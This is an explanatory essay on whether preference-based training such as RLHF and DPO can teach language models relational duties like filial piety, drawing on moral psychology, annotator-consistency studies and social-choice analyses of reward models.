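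A model may learn little about what children owe their parents from varied answers to questions about gardens and entrance tests. The number of prompts about family duty in preference data therefore matters, but nobody seems to have counted them.

The closest early attempt was *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024). Five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic's early crowd workers. Seeking practical information accounted for 37% of the examples and wisdom or knowledge for another 31%. "Duty and accountability" came third at 9.5%, but it covers obligations to society and at work, and Obi and colleagues' example is a model advising someone not to rob their dentist. None of the seven categories is about family, so a question about an ageing father could have been labelled as duty, empathy or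 well-being.

Later work shows that such data contains moral claims, but not how many concern parents. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether preference data rewards models for agreeing with users, partly by using a model to sort users' claims by subject. It covered HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. In each, more than 100 comparisons involved a contested moral or interpersonal claim. That category also includes claims about friends, colleagues and former partners, and it excludes bare questions such as "Should I go?" because they make no claim.

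The datasets covered different mixes of subjects. Community Alignment may well contain more about family than most, because Zhang and colleagues invited annotators to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or relationships. Its ready-made prompts may be less useful here, because the researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid physical health, emotional health and politics, which could easily have ruled out a question about frail parents.

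Even when a prompt raises a moral question, annotators may not choose on moral grounds. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) searched for ethical keywords in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer 2, another preference dataset, and found them in 1.8% of records. The figure was 9.1% in PRISM's opening survey, where people described what they wanted from AI in general. The two groups were answering different questions, so this doesn't show that annotators ignore their morals when choosing between answers. But most of their choices are about whether an answer is correct and direct.

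Much less is known about commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published, reports that InstructGPT's preference data covered about 51,000 prompts, some 41,000 of them from OpenAI's customers. It found no further information on how the company selected prompts for GPT-4 and later models.

These losses multiply quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, as a guess, that one in a thousand of those 51,000 prompts, or 51, was about duties to parents. If 15% of them came with an answer like C, about eight did. If 20% of annotators favoured C and one annotator judged each prompt, the whole dataset would contain only one or two votes for it. Deliberately varied answers would raise that to about six. To get many more, the developer would have to add prompts about parents. That shortage is probably the easiest of these to fix, since anyone who knows the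 norm can write such prompts.

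## Whether comparing two answers can record a duty to a parent

Suppose someone in the pool favours answer C, finds a well-written version of it among the candidates, and chooses it over A. The dataset then gains a prompt, two answers and a mark beside one of them. Some critics think that no number of these marks could teach a model what a child owes a parent, because a duty differs in kind from a preference. Whether they are right depends on what such a duty involves and on what "preference" means.

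### What a duty to a parent involves

The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic quoted in *The impact of college students’ dual filial piety on filial practice*, makes a point similar to Confucius's complaint that feeding one's parents is not enough. It ranks respecting one's parents highest, not disgracing them next, and being able to support them lowest. An eldest child who took the job abroad and sent home half the salary would only have supported them, the lowest of the three.

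According to *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, filial piety emphasized affection between parent and child before 221 BCE, and rank within the family from 202 BCE to 1911. The psychologists Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford included both in their dual filial piety model. In *Filial piety as a universal construct*, Bedford, Yeh and Tan (2022) write that reciprocal filial piety expresses love and a need for closeness to one's parents. Authoritarian filial piety comes from a need to belong, and the child learns to obey parents and social norms to win approval and avoid punishment. *Chinese students’ filial piety beliefs and procrastination in mathematics learning* quotes more concrete definitions. The reciprocal kind means looking after your parents emotionally, physically and financially, out of gratitude for their effort in raising you. The authoritarian kind means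 suppressing your own wishes and complying with theirs because they are your seniors.

Reciprocal and authoritarian filial piety overlap with care and deference, but care and deference describe what a child does, while the dual model mostly describes why. A daughter who nurses her mother only because her relatives would shame her if she didn't gives care for authoritarian reasons, and a son who takes his father's advice because he loves and trusts him defers for reciprocal ones. *Adolescents’ Filial Piety Attitudes in Relation to Their Perceived Parenting Styles* identifies the key difference as how well each kind of filial piety fits a young person's need to run their own life.

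Other traditions also derive duties from relationships. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) wants AI developers to draw on Ubuntu and feminist ethics, arguing that what is right depends on the dynamics of the situation. People often sum up Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from southern Africa, in the saying that a person is a person through other people. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets Ubuntu to mean, roughly, that acts are right when they honour relationships in which people share a way of life and look after one another. On that reading, the eldest child's ties to the extended family help determine what is right, so the family's opinion is more than social pressure. Care ethics, which grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s, starts from the needs of a particular person. For the philosopher Nel Noddings, caring is complete only when the other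 person receives it as care, so an excellent nurse whom the parents resent might not be enough.

The most systematic account comes from psychology. Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, argue that nobody can say whether an act is right without knowing what relationship it takes place in. They propose four moral motives:

- **Unity:** people look after members of their group according to need, regardless of merit or repayment.
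- **Hierarchy:** juniors respect and obey seniors, who must guide and protect them in return.
- **Equality:** people keep things in balance, for instance by taking turns.
- **Proportionality:** people match rewards to contributions and weigh benefits against costs.

All four motives can bear on the eldest child at once. The parents' frailty is a matter of Unity, and their authority over the child one of Hierarchy. A younger sister who says she did the last five years of care is appealing to Equality, and a friend who compares the salary with the price of a nurse is using Proportionality. Rai and Fiske point out that two people who both weigh costs and benefits may disagree about the result but agree on the method. Someone acting on a different motive may find the calculation contemptible. The theory describes how people moralize and does not endorse the results, since Rai and Fiske also use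 it to explain honour killings.

Four features of these duties matter for training. The first, which defines them, is that the child owes them to particular people. If two friends living abroad each paid for the care of the other's parents, all four parents would be looked after, but many people would feel that both friends had failed their own parents.

What the child owes also depends on the roles of everyone involved. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans, representative for age, race and gender, what 20 kinds of relationship ought to provide, in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. Participants' expectations for parents and children under 18 were close to those for teachers and students and for bosses and employees, where authority is very unequal. Their expectations for parents and adult children were close to those for siblings and extended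 family, where care matters most. Ratings varied more for hierarchy than for care. An American annotator could therefore take care for elders very seriously and still think answer C adds nothing to answer B.

In a second study, 1,320 Americans judged how wrong various actions would be in ten of these relationships. The norms from the first study predicted their judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. *Author Correction* (2024), by Earp and colleagues, corrects one description of the results to say that people judged an action more harshly if it weakened several functions of a relationship at once. In a family that expects both care and deference, leaving might therefore seem wrong on both counts. This is a guess, because the ten relationships included parents with young children but not parents with adult children.

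Shared history matters too. *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States* describes reciprocal filial piety as growing out of many good interactions between parent and child. A father who left when his son was six would have a weaker claim on this basis, though perhaps an equal one based on rank. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* describes care as help that does not depend on a return, unlike the tit-for-tat that is enough between strangers, so the child's gratitude is not quite the repayment of a debt.

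Finally, the duty binds even children who don't want it. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, people may judge it gravely wrong not to help a family member but acceptable for a seller not to help a customer. They also give less moral credit for helping close relatives than for helping strangers, which suggests that they see help within the family as required. Duties to strangers can also be unwelcome, but binding people regardless of what they want is what makes a duty look least like a preference.

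### The argument that a duty is not a preference

The strong claim against preference training has three premises:

1. A relational duty is not a preference.
2. A preference comparison records only a preference.
3. A model can learn from comparisons only what they record.

If all three are true, preference training cannot teach a model what a child owes a parent.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that preference optimization "cannot represent relational ethics at all", because a preference is something a user would choose if asked, whereas an obligation can arise without anyone choosing it. They are writing about the obligations a company takes on when it designs a chatbot that people become attached to, rather than duties to parents. One of their cases is Replika, a companion app whose owner changed the chatbot's personality without notice in February 2023 and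 left many users grieving. Still, the argument extends fairly naturally to families, since nobody chooses their parents.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains more fully why a comparison records so little. It calls "preference" a thin concept, because a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Thick concepts, such as health or beauty, describe a thing as well as evaluate it, and filial piety is presumably one. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways those people would accept.

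Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that "preference" can mean several things, including liking one option more and judging it better all things considered. The strong claim seems to switch between these two meanings. If a preference is a liking, the first premise is true, because an eldest child can owe her parents something she would hate to do. But the second premise is then false, because an annotator can dislike answer C, wish it were wrong, and still mark it as better because she thinks the child has a duty to stay. If a preference is a judgment about what is better, the second premise is roughly true, and the first is still true because a duty is not a judgment. But the strong claim no longer follows, because people can make judgments about duties and a model could learn from those judgments.

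Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that, in current practice, annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they would personally enjoy. The developer uses those judgments to teach the model an approximation of the standard. Annotators who can apply a standard of harmlessness can presumably also apply one of filial duty.

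There is also some evidence that finished models represent relational duties, whatever stage of training they learned them in. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models predicted people would give loyalty more weight in closer relationships, yet gave it little weight in their own decisions. The difficulty for those models, at least, was in how they decided, not in representing the duty.

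### What a single score can express

A reward model's score r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as on the answer y, so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers C to A is

$$P(C \succ A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,C) - r(x,A))}}$$

In an invented example, an eldest child whose siblings cannot cope writes the prompt, and C scores one point above A. The formula gives C a 73% chance of winning. When the prompt comes from the youngest of four, whose siblings all live next door to the parents, C scores one point below A and its chance falls to 27%. A reward model can therefore express duties that vary with role, as long as the prompt states the role.

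The same reply works for promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual reward functions, which add up a separate reward for each moment, cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise unless each moment includes a record of everything relevant that came before. But a reward model for language scores a whole answer given the whole prompt. If the child writes "I promised my father I would look after my mother", the promise is part of the prompt x and can affect the score.

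However, a model may be able to express a pattern without learning it. If every letter about ageing parents came from an eldest child and C always won, the model might just as easily learn that everyone should stay at home. To teach it that the eldest's role matters, the developer would need letters from both eldest and younger children, and annotators who judge the two differently.

A single score also represents hard choices poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for decisions in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, but not for sharp moral dilemmas. Two options may be good in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equal either, and a score cannot show this. Suppose taking a job and caring for a parent get equal scores because an annotator cannot rank them. If the employer then adds a small bonus, the job's score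 goes up and the job now ranks higher. Yet hardly anyone torn between the two would decide because of a small bonus.

In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should not pretend to know which option is best, and should help the person make an informed choice. Annotators could reward that behaviour too, by preferring a fourth answer that explains what is at stake and leaves the decision to the child. Someone who believes the child must stay would reasonably object that this answer is not neutral, because it presents a duty as one option among several.

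### What the letter leaves out

The reply works only for facts stated in the prompt. Suppose two eldest children send identical letters. One had parents who sold their home to pay for her schooling. The other's parents left him with an aunt for ten years and came back when they fell ill. A reward model must give C the same score in both cases, however many annotators are hired.

Annotators can partly work around this by rewarding answers that ask about the past before giving advice. But those answers would compete with ones that look complete, and an annotator in a hurry may think a question is less helpful. The model would also have to know which questions to ask. Someone from a community where the eldest son has special duties would ask about birth order, while someone from elsewhere might never think of it.

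Many duties to parents also take months to carry out. Answer B tells the child to arrange care before leaving, but whether that was good advice depends on whether the nurse stays, whether the child keeps phoning, and what happens when the father falls. An annotator usually judges the answer within minutes. Pasandi and Pasandi make the same objection about attachment to chatbots, which builds up over many conversations that might each look harmless. The objection applies to judging single answers, not to comparison itself. A developer could wait six months and then ask families to compare the advice they received, but this would be slow and expensive, and each family would know the outcome of only the course it had taken.

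The annotator is also outside the relationship. Outsiders can still recognize other people's duties, and Rai and Fiske expect the same four motives to guide people watching from outside. But applying these motives requires details that people inside the relationship know best, such as whose turn it is and who counts as senior. If Noddings is right that caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care, the parents are the best judges of answer B.

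Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, see this as a general weakness of RLHF, which leaves real users' situations implicit. They propose collecting annotators' and users' values and judgments in relation to specific situations, and adapting the system to the user's situation during use. That would help with the missing history if users were willing to tell a company that much about their families.

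### One choice, several reasons

Even when the letter contains everything relevant, an annotator's unrecorded reason for choosing C matters once the facts change. The table shows what four annotators who all chose C might say about two variations on the dilemma.

| Why the annotator chose C | A cousin moves in and can meet all the parents' needs | The parents sincerely want the child to go |
|---|---|---|
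| The parents need help | The child may go | The child should stay |
| The parents' wishes come first | The child should stay if they wish it | The child should go |
| The eldest's place is at home | The child should stay | The child should probably stay |
| C was the best written | No guidance | No guidance |

A model trained on the original comparison could learn any of these lessons, or a mixture of them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that values are hard to distinguish from other signals in preference orderings.

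*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how far verdicts and reasons can diverge. It used 500 short English scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of moral test questions, 100 from each of five areas of ethics. Seven language models and three people from a pool of five judged each scenario. In two of the areas, everyday morality and excuses for not doing one's duty, they could also select one or more of ten principles behind a judgment, including avoiding harm, keeping promises, gratitude and respect.

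The three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. Agreement on reasons was much lower. It was measured as the fraction of principles ticked by at least one of two judges that both had ticked. For everyday morality, the average was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For excuses, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24, respectively.

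In one scenario about excuses, a driver says he need not pay a toll because he has stolen the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong, reacting to the theft rather than to whether the excuse had any bearing on the toll. Across these scenarios, the human annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, at 27% of mentions. The models cited it far less often, and cited harm, respect and justice more often.

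This is some evidence that models underrate duties that arise from the history between particular people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also suggests this, since many models' judgments shifted less than people's when, for example, a parent replaced a stranger. But Machidon and colleagues' annotators were five people with a broadly Central European background, and the study's list of principles did not include duties to parents. The principles a model selects also may not reveal what produced its verdict.

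The human annotators' low agreement on principles may matter more for preference training. They usually reached the same verdict, but two of them typically shared well under half of the principles that either had ticked. A dataset of verdicts alone would make them look almost unanimous, and a developer could not tell from it which of their reasons the model ought to learn.

Enough comparisons could in principle separate the reasons, because annotators with different reasons would respond differently when the developer varied the facts. But five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is the eldest and whether the parents want the child to go, already give 32 versions of one letter. If one prompt in a thousand is about parents, as guessed earlier, InstructGPT's whole dataset would contain only about 50 such prompts. Asking annotators to write down their reasons would be more direct, but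 the standard method does not use written reasons.

### Choices that change with the wording

The argument so far has assumed that an annotator who chooses C has a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this is generally true. Surveys have long shown that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator may favour A if she first notices that the job would "transform" the child's future, but C if she first notices that the parents are struggling.

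Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this instability in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rate items from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

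One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one participant gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, about 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

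The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a participant gave different ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. They attributed 25 to the participant having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. These figures don't measure how common such responses are overall, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The cases do suggest that the cause varies by subject. Inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk came from people with no real opinion, while those on moral or political subjects mostly reflected opinions formed on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on opinions formed on the spot, for example by treating them as a weak preference when someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts.

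Comparisons might be steadier than these ratings. An annotator might give C 60 points one day and 80 the next but still put it above A both times. PRISM participants also rated opening answers alongside up to three others, so some of the swings may reflect which other answers they saw. And a belief about parents held since childhood is probably firmer than an opinion about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Showing the same annotators the eldest child's letter twice, some weeks apart and in different words, would test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

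When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Part of the effect may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

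Consistency checks also miss cases where annotators understand the question differently but each apply their own understanding consistently. This problem may be more serious for relational duties. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. With the eldest child, one annotator might ask which answer helps the person writing, and another which answer helps the family. Both would pass every consistency check, and their answers would be recorded as a disagreement even though they were answering different questions.

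For a minority norm, unstable choices are a particular nuisance because they can outnumber the sincere ones. Suppose that 3% of a pool always choose C over A out of conviction, and that the other 97% generally favour A but choose C one time in ten, depending on their mood or the wording. C then wins

$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.10 = 0.127$$

or about 12.7% of the comparisons. Fewer than a quarter of those wins come from people who believe the child has a duty to stay, and nothing in the comparisons themselves marks which ones they are.

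## How many annotators' choices become one score

The comparisons about the eldest child may include votes for C from annotators who are convinced of it, votes that the annotator would reverse next week, and many votes for A. Training has to turn all of them into one score per answer. Engineers usually treat this as a statistical problem of finding the scores that best predict the choices. It is also a kind of election, because the scores determine whose choices prevail when annotators disagree.

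### Fitting the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose score leads by t points wins a comparison with probability

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

so a lead of three points, for example, gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

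over all the comparisons. As in DPO, each comparison pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, and less expected choices push harder. If the model gives C a 73% chance of beating A and C wins, the push has a size of 0.27. If C loses, the push is 0.73 in the other direction. The scores stop moving when the pushes cancel out.

Suppose A and C are the only answers, and 80% of annotators choose A. The pushes cancel when the model predicts 80%, which requires A to lead by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. Without the other 20%, A's lead would keep growing. But the same lead could come from a pool in which nobody feels strongly and every annotator picks A four times out of five. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey connecting preference training with voting theory, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard method assumes something like this second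 pool, treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when annotators really differ. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on income, so it learns to score answers lower when they mention the grant. In the case of the eldest child, the hidden context might be an annotator's own birth order or just a passing mood.

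Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over its rivals.

The proof follows from the pushes cancelling out. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

$$\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

P on the right is the actual share of choices that favour y over z, so the sum is y's Borda count apart from a constant factor. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for y. (Both sums count y against itself as a tie.) If we replace r(y) on the left with a variable t, we get a function that is the same for every answer and always rises with t. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it wins more often. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician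 Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and the freedom to give each answer any score. A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, so changing one answer's score also changes others. This can break the most basic guarantee of a voting rule, that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen with a simple reward model that only adds up fixed features of the text. The proof does not show how often it happens.

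An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that real reward models average over information missing from their input. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. The researchers trained reward models on each half of the data and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs and the harmlessness model in 4%. The combined model did so in 25%, a result neither group of annotators had asked for.

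### A pool with two views

This invented example shows what the Borda count does to a minority norm. Among the annotators, 80% think the eldest child should feel free to go, and 20% think leaving the parents would be a serious wrong. Each annotator rates the answers from 0 to 10 and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own ratings as the scores. Every pair of answers comes up equally often.

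| | A: take the job | B: go, but arrange care first | C: stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the majority (80%) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Value to the minority (20%) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean value | 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Average win rate | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Fitted score, counting C as 0 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 0 |

B has the highest mean value because the majority likes it almost as much as A and the minority finds it acceptable. But A wins more comparisons and scores 0.3 points higher than B. Later optimization of the language model can turn this small lead into a large difference in the model's outputs.

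Whether the highest score goes to the answer with the highest mean value depends on the size of the minority. B has the highest mean value once the minority exceeds about 11% of the pool, but it gets the highest score only above about 32%. Between those two thresholds, the reward model gives the highest score to an answer that the minority finds intolerable, although another answer would be only one point out of ten worse for the majority.

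This happens mainly because the information that favours B is lost before the votes are counted, rather than because of Borda. In the same pool, A also beats B in a plain majority vote, with 58% of the choices, and B would need a minority of about 32% to win that vote too. Almost any sensible rule that used only these win rates would choose A.

### What a comparison leaves out

The missing information is mostly how strongly annotators feel. A majority annotator who slightly prefers A to B picks A 73% of the time. A minority annotator, for whom B is eight points better, picks B 99.97% of the time. If B were only four points better, she would still pick it 98.2% of the time, so halving the strength of her preference changes fewer than two choices in a hundred.

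If the minority values A at 5 instead of 0, the mean value of A rises to 9.0, which makes A better than B on average. But B's share of the comparisons with A falls only from 41.5% to 40.6%. A developer who saw one of these percentages could not reasonably infer how much the losing side had at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no fixed procedure can always recover the order of the mean values.

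The little information that survives comes from annotators' inconsistency. If every annotator always chose the answer they valued more, B would beat C among the majority and A among the minority, so its average win rate would be exactly 0.5 whatever the size of the two groups. A would come first in any pool with a minority below half, and C in any pool with one above half, so B, the compromise, would never win. B can win in the example only because majority annotators sometimes choose it over A, which shows that they don't mind B very much.

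This seems to conflict with a common description of the Borda count as a rule that favours compromise. Halpern and colleagues write that it rewards answers acceptable to many people over those with passionate supporters and opponents. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason chatbots can seem like "the safe average". Both descriptions are right about some populations, and a small change to the example produces such a population.

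Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. If we replace the colours with answers for the eldest child, three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Across all the pairwise comparisons, B wins seven times, A six times and C twice. B comes first even though three of the five annotators prefer A to both other answers. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two.

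Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a defect, since adding an option that nobody ranks first should not change the winner. But it can help a minority norm. The two annotators get an acceptable answer because C is among the candidates and B beats it. Including an answer like C can therefore help a milder version of the norm, even when C cannot win. The same sensitivity can also work against a norm. Language models often write many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such copies can change the scores of all the other answers.

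Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the three who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, A would win six comparisons, C five and B four. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this incentive to misreport preferences as a weakness of preference training. It probably matters little for a paid annotator who judges a few hundred unrelated prompts, but it could matter for an organized group that knew its choices would train a public model.

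Whether strength of feeling should count is a separate question. The mean values in the table are meaningful only if one person's 10 means the same as another's, which is hard to check and which some economists would reject. Counting each person's choices equally avoids that assumption. It also limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Someone who regards the eldest child's departure as a catastrophe might be protecting frail parents or might be unable to bear other people's freedom, and the comparison treats both alike.

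The problem is specific to shared convictions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if disagreement just added random variation, drawn independently and in the same way for every answer, the fitted scores would usually put the answers in the same order as their mean values. A norm instead lowers A and raises C for everyone who holds it, and doesn't change anyone else's ratings.

### Voting on the labels first

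Developers sometimes have several people judge the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have done this, treating disagreement as noise. The practice makes the data cleaner but removes much of the remaining record of minority preferences.

Take a norm whose holders make up 20% of the pool, and assume that they always vote for C over A while everyone else votes for A. If one annotator judges each pair, C wins 20% of the comparisons. If a panel of five votes, C needs at least three holders on the panel, and the probability of that is

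$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. With a panel of eleven it would be about 1%. For a norm that 3% of the pool holds, a panel of five would reduce C's wins from 3 in 100 to roughly 1 in 4,000.

InstructGPT's developers saved money by not collecting second opinions, and this probably represented minority views better than a careful panel would have. In the three-answer worked example, having a panel of five decide every pair by majority vote would cut answer C's average win rate from 0.25 to 0.11.

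With very large panels, the fitted scores no longer follow the Borda count but the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority votes each one wins. A 51% to 49% win then counts the same as a unanimous one.

The best recent evidence on real votes comes from labelling harmful text, not from advice about families. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the usual practice is to keep the majority label. The three workers did not all agree on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw some kind of harm but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate.

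These disputes look like differences in judgement rather than carelessness. The workers also highlighted the words that led to their decision. When two workers disagreed about hate versus offence, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same things but drawn the line between hate and offence in different places, much as two people might agree that the parents are struggling but disagree about whether the child must stay.

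Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model on the majority labels. It was right about 80% of the time on posts that the workers had agreed on and 58% on disputed ones. Some drop is inevitable, because no single label can match three people who disagree. More worryingly, the model's wrong answers on posts at the boundary between hate and offence had an average confidence of 0.71. The vote had removed every sign of disagreement from the labels, so the model was not trained to be less confident on contested posts.

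Keeping the separate votes in the training data did not help much. A second model learned from the actual split, such as two thirds "hate" and one third "offensive", and did no better on disputed posts. A third learned to imitate 106 individual workers and then averaged their predicted labels. Its confidence in its wrong answers fell to 0.50, but its accuracy on disputed posts also fell, to 55%. The averaging may be part of the reason, since it merges the separate views again. All three models agreed with a dissenting worker on only about 30% of disputed posts.

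Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models have the same problem but did not test any. HateXplain also includes no information about who the workers were, and with three labels per post, a lone dissenter may have misread the post. The study therefore shows that a vote can hide real, patterned disagreement, but not that the dissenters shared a culture or a norm.

### How far the average can fall

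In the worked example, the pool as a whole loses little. Preference training picks an answer with a mean value of 8.0 when one with a mean of 8.8 was available, a ratio of 1.1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how large this ratio could become. They define a method's distortion as the best average value any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value the trained model achieves, in the worst possible population. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best average value available.

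They assume that everybody's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$$

Here u is how much that person values an answer, and s is how sharply people distinguish between answers, which is assumed to be the same for everyone. People choose almost at random when s is near zero, and nearly always choose the answer they value more when s is large. The worked example has s = 10 when its values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

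Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 5 when s is 10. The population that proves this could easily be one with a minority norm. In a version with s = 10, just under 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The majority votes against the special answer slightly more than half the time, because it barely cares. The minority votes for it almost every time. The two effects cancel, and every comparison comes out even. On average the special answer is worth five times as much as any other, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

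For RLHF itself, Gölz and colleagues first considered training without the penalty for straying from the starting model. The model then always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Its worst-case distortion is at least roughly s when s is large, and they showed that it grows no faster than s². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since narrowed the gap. They proved an upper limit of

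$$s\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

for people who rank all the answers, however many there are. That is exactly twice the unavoidable loss. With s at 10, the guaranteed limit improves from 25 to 10.

Gölz and colleagues proved that when developers train with the penalty, as they normally do, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no limit.

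A small example with s = 10 shows how this happens. Almost everyone values answer Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but three people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z. X and Y both lose to Z almost every time, but Y loses slightly less often because those three people prefer it, so it scores higher than X. Suppose the starting model hardly ever writes Z. The penalty keeps training from moving the model far towards Z, so the practical choice is between X and Y, and the model learns to give Y. Training has accidentally favoured a tiny minority over nearly everyone else, and the average person gets a value of 0.0003, less than 1/300 of the 0.1 that X would have given.

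The example depends on people comparing answers with Z, which the model in training was never going to produce. Gölz and colleagues pointed this out and left open what happens when the comparisons involve answers that the starting model generates.

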